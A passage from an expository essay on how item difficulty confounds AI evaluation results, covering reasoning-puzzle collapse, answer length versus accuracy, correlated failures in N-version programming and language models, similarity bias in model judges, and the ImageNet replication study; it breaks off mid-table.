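The precision figures depend on GPT-5.4's decisions about which keys are wrong, which it made by combining the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, they will reject a correct key, and a judge of the same kind may then agree with them. Human experts would be a better check for items where that is likely. The method also needs some variation in the results, so Land and Bikel left out items on which every model other than the dedicated reward models gave the same answer. A curve fitted to unanimous failures can't distinguish a wrong key from a question that is too hard for all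 the models.

### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

A dispute in 2025 concerned two other items in the table, output limits and bundled steps, and a fault the table omits, puzzles with no solution. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle in varying sizes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present.

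The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could write up to 64,000 tokens. As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined and then collapsed to almost zero. Near the collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the design of the test. At ten tokens per move, listing the moves for the Tower of Hanoi takes about 41,000 tokens with 12 disks and about 82,000 with 13, which exceeds the token limit. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models could only score zero. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though the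 number of trials was small.

Lawsen was right about the unsolvable puzzles. The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* drops them, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. But the output limit can't explain most of the collapse, which began at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes at most about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop before reaching the limit, since some wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long.

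The direct check is to ask for only a few moves at a time. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, restarting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still struggled at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) let a model make one move at a time and see the resulting position. This didn't delay the collapse either.

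Small, independent slips that add up over more moves don't fully explain why models fail on larger puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues report that on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, the first failure typically came at about move 40. If every move carried the same risk, a model with that failure rate would finish the 31 moves for five disks only about half of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks, so the risk per move seems to rise with the size of the puzzle.

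The failures were still avoidable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gave each move of a 20-disk puzzle to a separate agent, took votes on every move and discarded suspicious responses. The system completed more than a million moves without an error. Because the system combined all three measures, the result doesn't show how much splitting the task contributed on its own.

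A puzzle's size can be a bad measure of its difficulty, as in River Crossing. With a boat for four, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. In the original study, models often failed on puzzles with three pairs, which take only 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that such puzzles may be rare in training data.

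The two sides' results on the Tower of Hanoi are easier to reconcile than their papers' titles suggest. The models did no better when they were given the algorithm, and they could easily write a program to solve the puzzle. Both results suggest that they knew how to solve it but couldn't carry out a long series of moves reliably.

### Do long answers cause errors?

Reasoning length is the best-studied case in which difficulty itself may be the confounder. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, gave 4,428 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark to three versions of OpenAI's reasoning models. Harder problems drew longer reasoning, and longer reasoning was less often right. To separate the two, the researchers divided the problems into four tiers of difficulty and fitted a logistic regression:

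log odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × tokens + tier effect + domain effect

With tier and domain (the branch of mathematics) held fixed, each additional 1,000 tokens of reasoning was associated with a drop in accuracy of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini on its medium setting and 0.81 for o3-mini on its high setting. Ballon and colleagues note that the last two figures differ less than they seem to, because the high setting used at least twice as many tokens on every kind of problem, so each thousand was a smaller share of the total.

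The paper offers two possible explanations for the link between longer reasoning and wrong answers. Models may reason more about problems they can't solve, or longer reasoning may have more chances to go wrong. The paper's regression can't distinguish between these explanations. Each model answered each problem once, so every comparison is between different problems, and the tiers are the main control for differences in difficulty.

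Output limits may also contribute. An answer that hits the limit is long and almost always wrong. The limit was 25,000 tokens for o1-mini and the medium setting, and 100,000 for the high setting. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a limit of 32,768 tokens cut off less than 1% of answers on 500 MATH problems, and 7% to 11% of the reasoning models' answers on the harder AIME competition.

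### Why a rough measure of difficulty is not enough

Controlling for a measure of difficulty removes the influence of difficulty only if the measure is accurate. Suppose an increase of one standard deviation in difficulty raises length by 0.6 standard deviations and lowers success by the same amount, and length has no effect on success. Length and success then have a correlation of 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.36.

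An evaluator who could hold the true difficulty fixed would find a correlation of zero. But suppose the available measure has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of its variance comes from true difficulty and the rest is noise. Its correlation with true difficulty is √0.7 = 0.84, so its correlations with length and success are about 0.50 and −0.50. The correlation between length and success that remains after controlling for it is

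(−0.36 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) ≈ −0.14

So about 40% of the original correlation remains, although length does nothing. With a reliability of 0.9, −0.05 remains, and with 0.5, −0.22.

A larger sample makes the mistake more likely. With 4,428 problems, a correlation of −0.14 lies more than nine standard errors from zero, so any ordinary significance test would show an effect of length. In simulations, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that the rate of such false positives could approach 100% when samples were large and reliability was moderate. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* shows that an artefact led some later work to suggest that a less reliable measure might occasionally leave less bias.

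The reliability of Omni-MATH's difficulty levels is probably well below 0.7. According to *Omni-MATH* (2024), they come from the Art of Problem Solving site's contest ratings or, for contests the site doesn't rate, from GPT-4o. Li and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.34 between that site's scale and difficulty for language models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the results of 32 language models and found a correlation of 0.42 between the fitted difficulty of MATH problems and their human-assigned levels. If we treat fitted difficulty as the truth, squaring these correlations gives reliabilities of about 0.12 and 0.18. In the example above, a control that weak would only change the correlation from −0.36 to −0.33 or −0.32.

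The fitted difficulties contain noise too, so the true reliability is probably somewhat higher. Even so, the drop that Ballon and colleagues found is about what we would expect if length had no effect, though this doesn't prove it has none. *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* proposes a fairer test of whether the remaining correlation is larger than the imperfect control alone would leave. In the paper's simulations, false positives stayed near 5% however unreliable the measure was, but the test missed some weak effects.

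### Several answers to the same question

Comparing a model's answers to the same question is a better way to hold difficulty fixed, because it doesn't require measuring difficulty. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) had two small reasoning models answer thousands of school and competition problems ten times each, and ranked the ten answers to each problem by length. In three of the four combinations of model and test, accuracy peaked at the second- or fourth-shortest answer and then fell. In the fourth, the shortest answers were the most accurate. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 answers per problem and also found that longer answers to the same problem were less often right.

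Difficulty can't cause this pattern, because the question and the model stay the same, but the output limit could cause part of it. In the study by Su, Healey and colleagues, the limit was about 8,000 tokens and wrong answers to MATH problems averaged more than 6,000, so many of the longest answers probably scored zero because they were cut off.

People can show the opposite pattern. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people and reasoning models on the same visual puzzles, using item fixed effects, which give each puzzle its own baseline length. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, perhaps because some people gave up early. Across puzzles, success went with shorter times, because easier puzzles were both quicker and more often solved. These effects nearly cancelled out, so a comparison that ignored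 which puzzle people were attempting showed almost no difference in time between success and failure.

For the models, failed attempts were longer than successful ones, even on the same puzzle. But each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare different models. A puzzle that is especially hard for one model could make that model both write more and fail. On a test of relational reasoning, when Wang analysed the models separately from the people, the models' successful attempts were longer than their failed ones, though each model made only five to eight errors.

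### Attempts that get stuck

Comparing ten answers from one model to the same question can still mislead. On one attempt, the model may make a bad start, reason at length without making progress and end up with a wrong answer. The bad start is then another common cause of length and failure, and holding the question fixed doesn't remove it because it varies between attempts.

Some evidence supports this account. *Re²* cut off flawed reasoning at various points and let the model continue. The later the cut, the more often accuracy fell far below that of a fresh start. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* used GPT-5.5 to sort wrong answers about images by cause. Answers that failed because the model misread the picture or lacked a fact were about as long as right answers, and these errors usually came early. Only answers that failed because of faulty reasoning were much longer. We would not expect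 such a sharp division if length itself caused errors or if every kind of difficulty made answers longer.

The best way to find out whether answer length affects accuracy is to change it. Su, Healey and colleagues trained their two models to prefer the shorter of two answers, whether or not it was right. Answers became 30% to 60% shorter, and accuracy fluctuated without any significant decline. If length had been causing many of the errors, accuracy should have risen noticeably. The training may have changed the answers in other ways, but this experiment is still better evidence than any of the correlations.

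*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) deleted failed branches (lines of thought the model had tried and abandoned) from a model's reasoning and let the model continue from what was left. Accuracy rose by roughly 8–14%. Replacing a failed branch with a short summary also shortened the text but helped less, so the content of the branch seems to do harm even after the model has abandoned it. Stopping the model after a fixed number of tokens would leave that content in place.

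In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) tested two small models on 89 MATH problems, giving 178 model-problem pairs. Bulut cut each model's reasoning at several points, let it continue for about 1,000 more tokens, and compared its success rate with that of fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of the 178 pairs met the criteria for a partial solution that helped much more than fresh computation. In the nine cases where the token totals could match exactly, continuing beat restarting every time, by a median of 31 percentage points. These nine came from attempts whose late continuations had usually succeeded, so although the result seems to count against the idea that long reasoning traps a model, it doesn't tell us about attempts that were going badly.

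Bulut also varied the token limit on the fresh attempts, which is the table's check for output limits. On problems that the models didn't solve almost at once, raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens increased Ministral-3's solve rate from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4's stayed at 10–12%.

The same study shows how easily a problem's difficulty can be mistaken for information about a particular attempt. Other researchers had trained probes to predict, from a model's internal state early in its reasoning, whether it will succeed. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When Bulut compared answers to different problems, a probe that read the state after four tokens scored 0.849, but it scored 0.496 when the answers compared were to the same problem. In a separate set of 192,315 answers, predicting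 each result from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem scored 0.873, without any information about the attempt itself.

If S is the score over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and λ is the share of those pairs that come from the same problem, then

S = λ × S(same problem) + (1 − λ) × S(different problems)

When a model answers each problem only once, λ is zero, and the score can't show whether the probe has learned anything about the attempt other than which problem it was for.

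### Items chosen because models failed them

We saw that removing the items that models solve can make two models' results correlate negatively. It can also create a correlation between two unrelated features of the items, because both features affect failure, which makes failure a collider.

Suppose 30% of a pool of items are hard, 10% have wrong answer keys, and the two are unrelated. Models fail an item if it is hard or its key is wrong, so they fail 37% of the pool. If a test builder keeps only those items, the share with wrong keys rises from 10% to 27%. In the new test, 10% of the hard items have wrong keys, but all of the easy ones do, since nothing else could have made the models fail them. Difficulty and wrong keys now have a correlation of −0.79, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that people write keys more carefully for hard questions.

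The same thing happens when a researcher studies only wrong answers. Difficulty is enough to explain a failure on a hard question, but a failure on an easy one must have another cause, such as a bad start that led to a long, confused answer. Such answers will therefore be more common among failures on easy questions than among failures on hard ones, even if bad starts are equally common on both. This could make models seem especially prone to overthinking easy questions. Researchers can avoid this problem by including the right answers too.

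Choosing cases by their results also selects for luck. A solver with a 50% chance of success gets at least three out of four attempts right 31% of the time. Bulut therefore retested promising cases and required at least six successes out of eight, which the same solver would achieve 14% of the time. Of the 16 candidates for one model, 13 passed, while the only candidate for the other model failed. Repeated attempts correct for luck, but not for a wrong answer key.

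### When difficulty should not be held fixed

Controlling for difficulty is a mistake when difficulty is part of the effect under study. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much a confusing rewrite of some questions lowers accuracy. The rewrite makes the questions harder, and the added difficulty causes more wrong answers. Difficulty is then a mediator, a step between cause and effect. If the evaluator compares only original and rewritten questions of equal difficulty, the effect will vanish, because the comparison removes the added difficulty that lowers accuracy. The evaluator should control for difficulty only to test whether the rewrite also lowers accuracy in some other way.

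Length can be a mediator too. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how directly a model's internal state moves from its starting point to its end point as the model works through a problem. The path was less direct on harder problems. After they corrected for length, it was more direct on harder problems in all three domains (programming, mathematics and logic). Both results can be right, because hard problems lead to longer reasoning and longer paths tend to be less direct. The correction removes this effect of difficulty through length. The corrected result also depends on the assumption that nothing else affects both length and directness, but getting stuck might well affect both.

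Measuring difficulty by the model's own failures can create the same problem without the evaluator noticing. Suppose an odd word in half of the questions makes a model ramble, and the longer answers lower its success rate from 90% to 50%. The questions with the odd word then count as hard because the model fails them more often. If the evaluator holds failure rate fixed, length will seem to have no effect, although it caused all the extra errors. Human ratings or other models' results avoid this if the word doesn't affect them in the same way, but they are also the measures most likely to be too noisy to remove the influence of difficulty.

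## Do models fail together because the questions are hard or because the models are alike?

Software engineers asked this question about programs in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical software safer with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and people are experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce. Its appeal depends on how often the versions fail on the same input. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, both would fail on only one input in a million if their failures were independent.

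### Why independently written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. They consider everyone who might write a given program and define θ(x) as the share of those people's programs that would fail on input x. They call two teams independent if we draw both at random from this population and the first draw doesn't affect the second.

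On a particular input x, each program then fails with chance θ(x), and both fail with chance θ(x)². But in use the inputs vary, so we have to average over them. One program fails with chance E[θ], the average of θ over inputs, and the two fail together with chance E[θ²]. As with the two equally accurate models at the start, this is the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

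Independent failures would give only E[θ]². The two programs therefore fail independently only if θ is the same for every input that can occur.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the result without algebra. If one program fails, the input was probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too. For example, in flight-control software, landing in severe wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in perfect weather.

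Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with five possible inputs:

| Input | How often it occurs | Share of programs that fail (θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 |

A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but they do so on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. Voting can raise the failure rate. At least two of three programs fail on input x with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which averages 0.63% here, compared with 0.58% for a single program. Adding more voters pushes the rate towards 0.85%, because most programs fail on inputs 3 and 4, so a large enough vote will nearly always be wrong on them.

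Eckhardt and Lee called θ the "intensity of coincident errors", and later writers called it difficulty. But θ depends on the programmers as well as the input. If they had all learned geometry from the same faulty textbook, θ would be high on every input that exposed the fault, just as it would be on a hard problem. Littlewood and colleagues point out that an input's difficulty depends on how people develop the programs. Hard inputs and similar programmers both increase the variance of θ, so we can't tell from the variance which of them makes programs fail together.

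### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at one American university and eighteen at another, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

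Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests, and on two of these, eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 tests with more than one failure. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

Knight and Leveson's counts also give estimates of Eckhardt and Lee's quantities. A randomly chosen program failed on 0.07% of tests, and a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13 tests in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for pairs would have been about 0.36 in a million, so the variance of θ accounts for nearly all the joint failures. A pair still failed together about 54 times less often than a single program failed, so adding a second program helped a great deal, though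 much less than it would have under independence. Littlewood and colleagues make a similar point about votes among three programs, which in this experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them.

The researchers could read the programs and find the mistakes, which is rarely possible with a language model. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and an early analysis found that every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle is 180 degrees at the middle point and zero at either end point. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another failed 37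 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

It's hard to tell whether this fault came from a hard input or from similarities between the programmers. The input is easy for anyone who remembers both cases, but forgetting one is a natural mistake. Programs with the same mistake also don't always fail on the same tests. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. This made their programs fail between 71 and 206 times each, but there were only eight tests on which more than one of them failed.

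Knight and Leveson suggested difficulty as one possible explanation, and the students named similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Another possibility was that compilers and testing tend to catch faults that only one programmer makes, so shared faults are more likely to remain. Finished programs would then be alike partly because of how people had checked them.

### Making programs fail on different inputs

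If similar programmers cause some of the joint failures, different methods of development should reduce them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the formula to cover this. Suppose teams using method A produce programs with failure chances θ_A(x), and teams using method B produce programs with chances θ_B(x). For one program of each kind,

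P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so programs of different types can fail together less often than independence predicts. Suppose half of the inputs test geometry and half test arithmetic. Type A programs fail on 3% of the geometry inputs and 1% of the arithmetic ones, while type B programs do the reverse. Both types fail on 2% of inputs overall, so independence predicts joint failures on 0.04%. A type A program and a type B program both fail on 0.03% of inputs, compared with 0.05% for two programs of the same type.

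A mixed pair can't fail together more often than the average of an A pair and a B pair, because 2θ_Aθ_B is never greater than θ_A² + θ_B². It can still do worse than the better of those two pairs if one method is poor. In votes of three, mixing methods doesn't always help, even when the methods are equally reliable.

It is doubtful that real methods differ enough to produce a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that experiment rather contrived. A negative covariance would also rule out a single difficulty that makes every program more likely to fail, as we saw for pairs of models.

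### The same wrong answer

Evaluators of language models have far more solvers to compare than Knight and Leveson had, and multiple-choice tests record which wrong answer each model chose. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. This keeps two accurate models from looking alike just because both are usually right.

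The baseline assumes that when a model is wrong, it picks each wrong option equally often. With four options, two such models would choose the same wrong option on a third of the questions they both miss. On the HELM leaderboard, which had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, pairs agreed on 60% of these shared errors on average. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, where most questions had ten options, they agreed on 42.3%, compared with the 12.7% the baseline predicts. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than the baseline predicts.

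The baseline doesn't account for some wrong options being more tempting than others. Suppose that on every question one wrong option attracts 75% of the errors and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two models that choose independently with these odds will pick the same wrong option on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the questions they both get wrong, almost exactly the HELM average. A wrong answer key has a similar effect, because every model that knows the true answer will choose the same "wrong" option. The 60% figure therefore doesn't show whether the models have anything in common beyond the questions they answered, since an option may be tempting because all the models learned from text that contained the same misconception.

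Differences between pairs of models are more informative, because a wrong option that every model is equally likely to choose raises agreement for all pairs and can't explain why some agree more than others of similar accuracy. Kim and colleagues held accuracy fixed and found that when two models were both wrong, coming from the same company made them more likely to give the same wrong answer, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. They could check for a shared base architecture only on Hugging Face, where it added 7.6 points. Some of the similarity between models therefore comes from their origins. But the average Hugging Face pair exceeded the baseline by 30 points, so most of the excess is common to models of different origins.

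One pair of models on HELM shared errors that are hard to attribute to the questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models are related.

More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Better models may be becoming more alike. Or models may stop making random errors as they improve, leaving mostly errors on questions with a very tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key. The regression can't separate these explanations because it includes features of the models but not of the questions.

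Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that includes right answers as well as wrong ones. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. Its observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to the probabilities it gives the options. The expected agreement is

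c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and k is the number of options. Then

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as the baseline predicts, and 1 means perfect agreement.

CAPA's baseline uses only each model's average accuracy, so differences in difficulty between questions can raise CAPA. If our two models from the start (90% right on easy questions, 30% on hard ones) answer questions with four options, and the wrong options are equally tempting, their expected agreement is 0.41 and their actual agreement is 0.53. CAPA is then about 0.20, even though only difficulty links the models' answers.

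Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models had clearly higher CAPA on both tests. The researchers found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions and concluded that difficulty wasn't a significant confounder of this trend. That is a reasonable argument about why stronger models are more alike than weaker ones, but it leaves open how much of the agreement at every level of accuracy comes from combining easy and hard questions.

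### Adding difficulty to the baseline

Jo and colleagues tested this by putting difficulty into the null model. They used 72 models and 14,042 questions from HELM, and 451 models and 11,994 questions from Hugging Face. They fitted two versions of an item response theory model, one in which all questions had the same difficulty and one in which difficulty could vary, and computed the residual correlations between models under each. They also computed the measures used by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues on the same data.

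Without differences in difficulty, the models looked strongly alike, as they did on the two earlier measures. With them, the correlations shrank considerably, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The four measures don't have the same scale, so the best comparison is between the two versions of item response theory, which differ only in whether difficulty can vary. (As we saw, the fitting itself pushes these correlations slightly below zero.)

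In this analysis an item was a question paired with one of its options, so HELM's 14,042 questions became 56,168 items. A model counts as correct on a wrong option if it doesn't choose that option. The fitted difficulty of a wrong option therefore reflects how many models chose it, and the null model can explain why models choose the same wrong option as well as why they fail the same question. The results changed little when Jo and colleagues used whole questions as items.

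The fitted difficulties came from the same models' answers, so the result does not establish that language models are much less alike than the earlier studies suggested. If all 72 models had learned the same false belief, the null model would attribute the resulting errors to the question and remove them.

### Fitting difficulty on similar models

The second experiment by Jo and colleagues shows that this can happen. They kept the null model in which questions vary in difficulty, but changed which language models they used to fit it. When they used only OpenAI's models on HELM, which probably have much in common, they found almost no correlation beyond what difficulty explained. As they added models from other companies and refitted the difficulties, the OpenAI models began to show correlation that difficulty didn't explain.

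They repeated the experiment with models whose design they could control. They trained 40 random forests (each combines the predictions of many decision trees), two logistic regressions and 15 small neural networks to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. When they fitted difficulty on the random forests alone, the correlations between forests looked like noise. When they added the other kinds of model to the fit, the similarity between forests reappeared.

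Suppose three copies of one model all fail a question. If we estimate the question's difficulty from the copies alone, each has a fitted chance of success of zero, as we saw with two solvers, so difficulty fully explains their shared failure. Now suppose that three other models of similar ability all solve the question. When we fit all six results, the question's estimated difficulty becomes moderate and each model's fitted chance of success is about one half. All three copies now do worse than the fit predicts, and this shared shortfall counts as a correlation between them.

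The fitted difficulties changed in the same way in the experiment. Many items appeared either very easy or very hard when the models were all similar, and the difficulties were spread more evenly when the models were more varied. Difficulty estimates therefore depend on which models are in the table, and an evaluator who wants to detect similarity among models needs to include some that don't share it.

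Testing similar models can make their likeness look like item difficulty, but adding models that are too different can cause the opposite error. In the last step of the census experiment, Jo and colleagues added 25 artificial models whose chances of success didn't depend on the item at all. Suppose an item is hard for every real model because the census record is misleading. The artificial models still get it right about 70% of the time on average, which lowers its estimated difficulty. The real models' shared failure then looks like a result of their likeness.

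### Why more answers don't settle it

Jo and colleagues don't decide between two explanations of the HELM results. The models may be independent once we allow for question difficulty, or they may be so similar that the fit hides the similarity. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same pattern of right and wrong answers. We can't choose the null model by goodness of fit either, because their theorems show that a flexible enough one can fit any table of answers.

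So they looked outside the table, at where the models came from. They fitted two abilities for each model to the results and plotted the models as points. On HELM, the points lay roughly along a line that followed overall accuracy. This suggests that one dimension describes the results well, but it isn't evidence that the models are independent, because all the HELM models could share weaknesses that only a model from outside the group would reveal.

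On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that had little to do with accuracy. The clusters matched the models' contributors, families and methods of development more closely than they matched differences in ability. An analysis of accuracy by type of question didn't support a split in which one cluster was good at mathematics and the other at reading, which would have made it reasonable to include a second ability in the null model. Jo and colleagues conclude that the null model shouldn't account for the second dimension, and that these models really are alike to some extent.

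This is better evidence than the size of a correlation, because it uses facts about the models that didn't come from their answers. It agrees with the finding of Kim and colleagues that models from the same company or with the same architecture share more errors. But it can detect only similarities that some models have and others lack. If every model on the leaderboard shared a misconception, there would be no separate cluster. The argument also depends on which question types the researchers compared, so the clusters could still reflect a skill that cuts across those types.

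Jo and colleagues advise evaluators to justify their choice of models and questions, and to include models from different developers and with different architectures. Before looking at the fit, evaluators should decide which kinds of agreement to treat as expected, such as agreement due to ability, difficulty or similar training. They should then repeat the analysis with several reasonable null models and, if the conclusion changes, look for the reason, as Jo and colleagues did when they examined the models' origins.

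Part of the disagreement is about what the word "alike" should cover. Suppose every current language model fails questions about the order of letters in a word because they all process text in chunks of several letters. Someone comparing two language models can reasonably call these questions hard, but for deciding whether a language model or a person should check the answers, the models should be called alike.

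### When one model checks another

Knight and Leveson describe proposals to reduce the work of testing by running two independently written versions of a program on large numbers of inputs and accepting the output whenever they agreed, without working out the right answer. If both versions made the same mistake, nobody would notice. Evaluators take the same risk when they use one language model to judge another.

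Suppose one of our two models judges the other's answers to four-option questions by accepting those that match its own. Each model is wrong on 40% of questions, and both are wrong on 25%. If their errors were independent, the judge would accept 0.40 × ⅓ = 13% of the other model's wrong answers. Because the same questions are hard for both, the judge is wrong on 62.5% of the questions the other model gets wrong, and accepts 21% of those wrong answers. If the two also choose the same wrong option on 60% of their shared errors, as the average HELM pair does, the judge accepts 37.5%.

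Kim and colleagues tested judges of this kind by using the judging model's answers as the answer key. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, often more so for models from the judge's company. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it got wrong.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers that up to 39 other models gave to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against 41%. Across the nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher scores. The correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the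 researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. They note that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores. Showing this would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

Similarity also matters when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the two were less alike at the start. When the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy gap, the correlation between similarity and gain shrank from −0.85 to −0.35 but remained statistically significant. They worry that people will rely more on AI judges as models' mistakes become harder to spot, just as those mistakes are becoming more alike.

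Whether the errors come from hard questions or from similarity between models matters for choosing a better judge, though it doesn't change how many errors the current judge misses. If shared training within one company causes the errors, a judge from another company should catch more of them, though the average gain is probably modest, given the differences of 2.2 and 6.6 points. If nearly all language models make the same errors, something else has to check the answers, such as a person, a calculator or a program that verifies proofs.

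Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error rate for each combination of model and judge on questions with known answers, which avoids having to choose a null model. But the result may not hold for other questions, because in Eckhardt and Lee's formula the rate of joint failure depends on the mix of inputs. A judge that misses few errors in this test may miss many more on questions people can't check.

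## Does accuracy fall on a new test set because its questions are harder?

When models score lower on a new test than on the one it replaces, the new questions may be harder. The old scores may also have been too high, because developers had tuned their models to the old test or trained them on its questions. The most thorough attempt to decide between these explanations concerns image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture.

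### Building ImageNet a second time

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost ten years. Developers had repeatedly used the test images to choose between designs, so the winning designs might have suited those particular images and not others. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new versions of both test sets in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took new pictures from the original sources and followed the same steps for choosing and labelling them, which gave 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

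Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the drop equals about five years of progress.

Random sampling couldn't explain the drop, since chance would move accuracy on 10,000 images by only about a point. Overfitting to the old test didn't fit the pattern either. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning, so they should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones, but they tended to lose less. The models' ranking hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, but acknowledged that overfitting could still have raised every model's old score by the same amount.

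### Selection frequency

To match the new ImageNet images to the old ones, Recht and colleagues used selection frequency, a measure of difficulty that didn't come from the classifiers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw a grid of 48 pictures and a category name, such as "goldfish", and clicked on every picture they thought belonged to it. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who clicked on it.

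The researchers built three new test sets from the same pool of candidates, with different rules for selection frequency:

| New test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original, category by category | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
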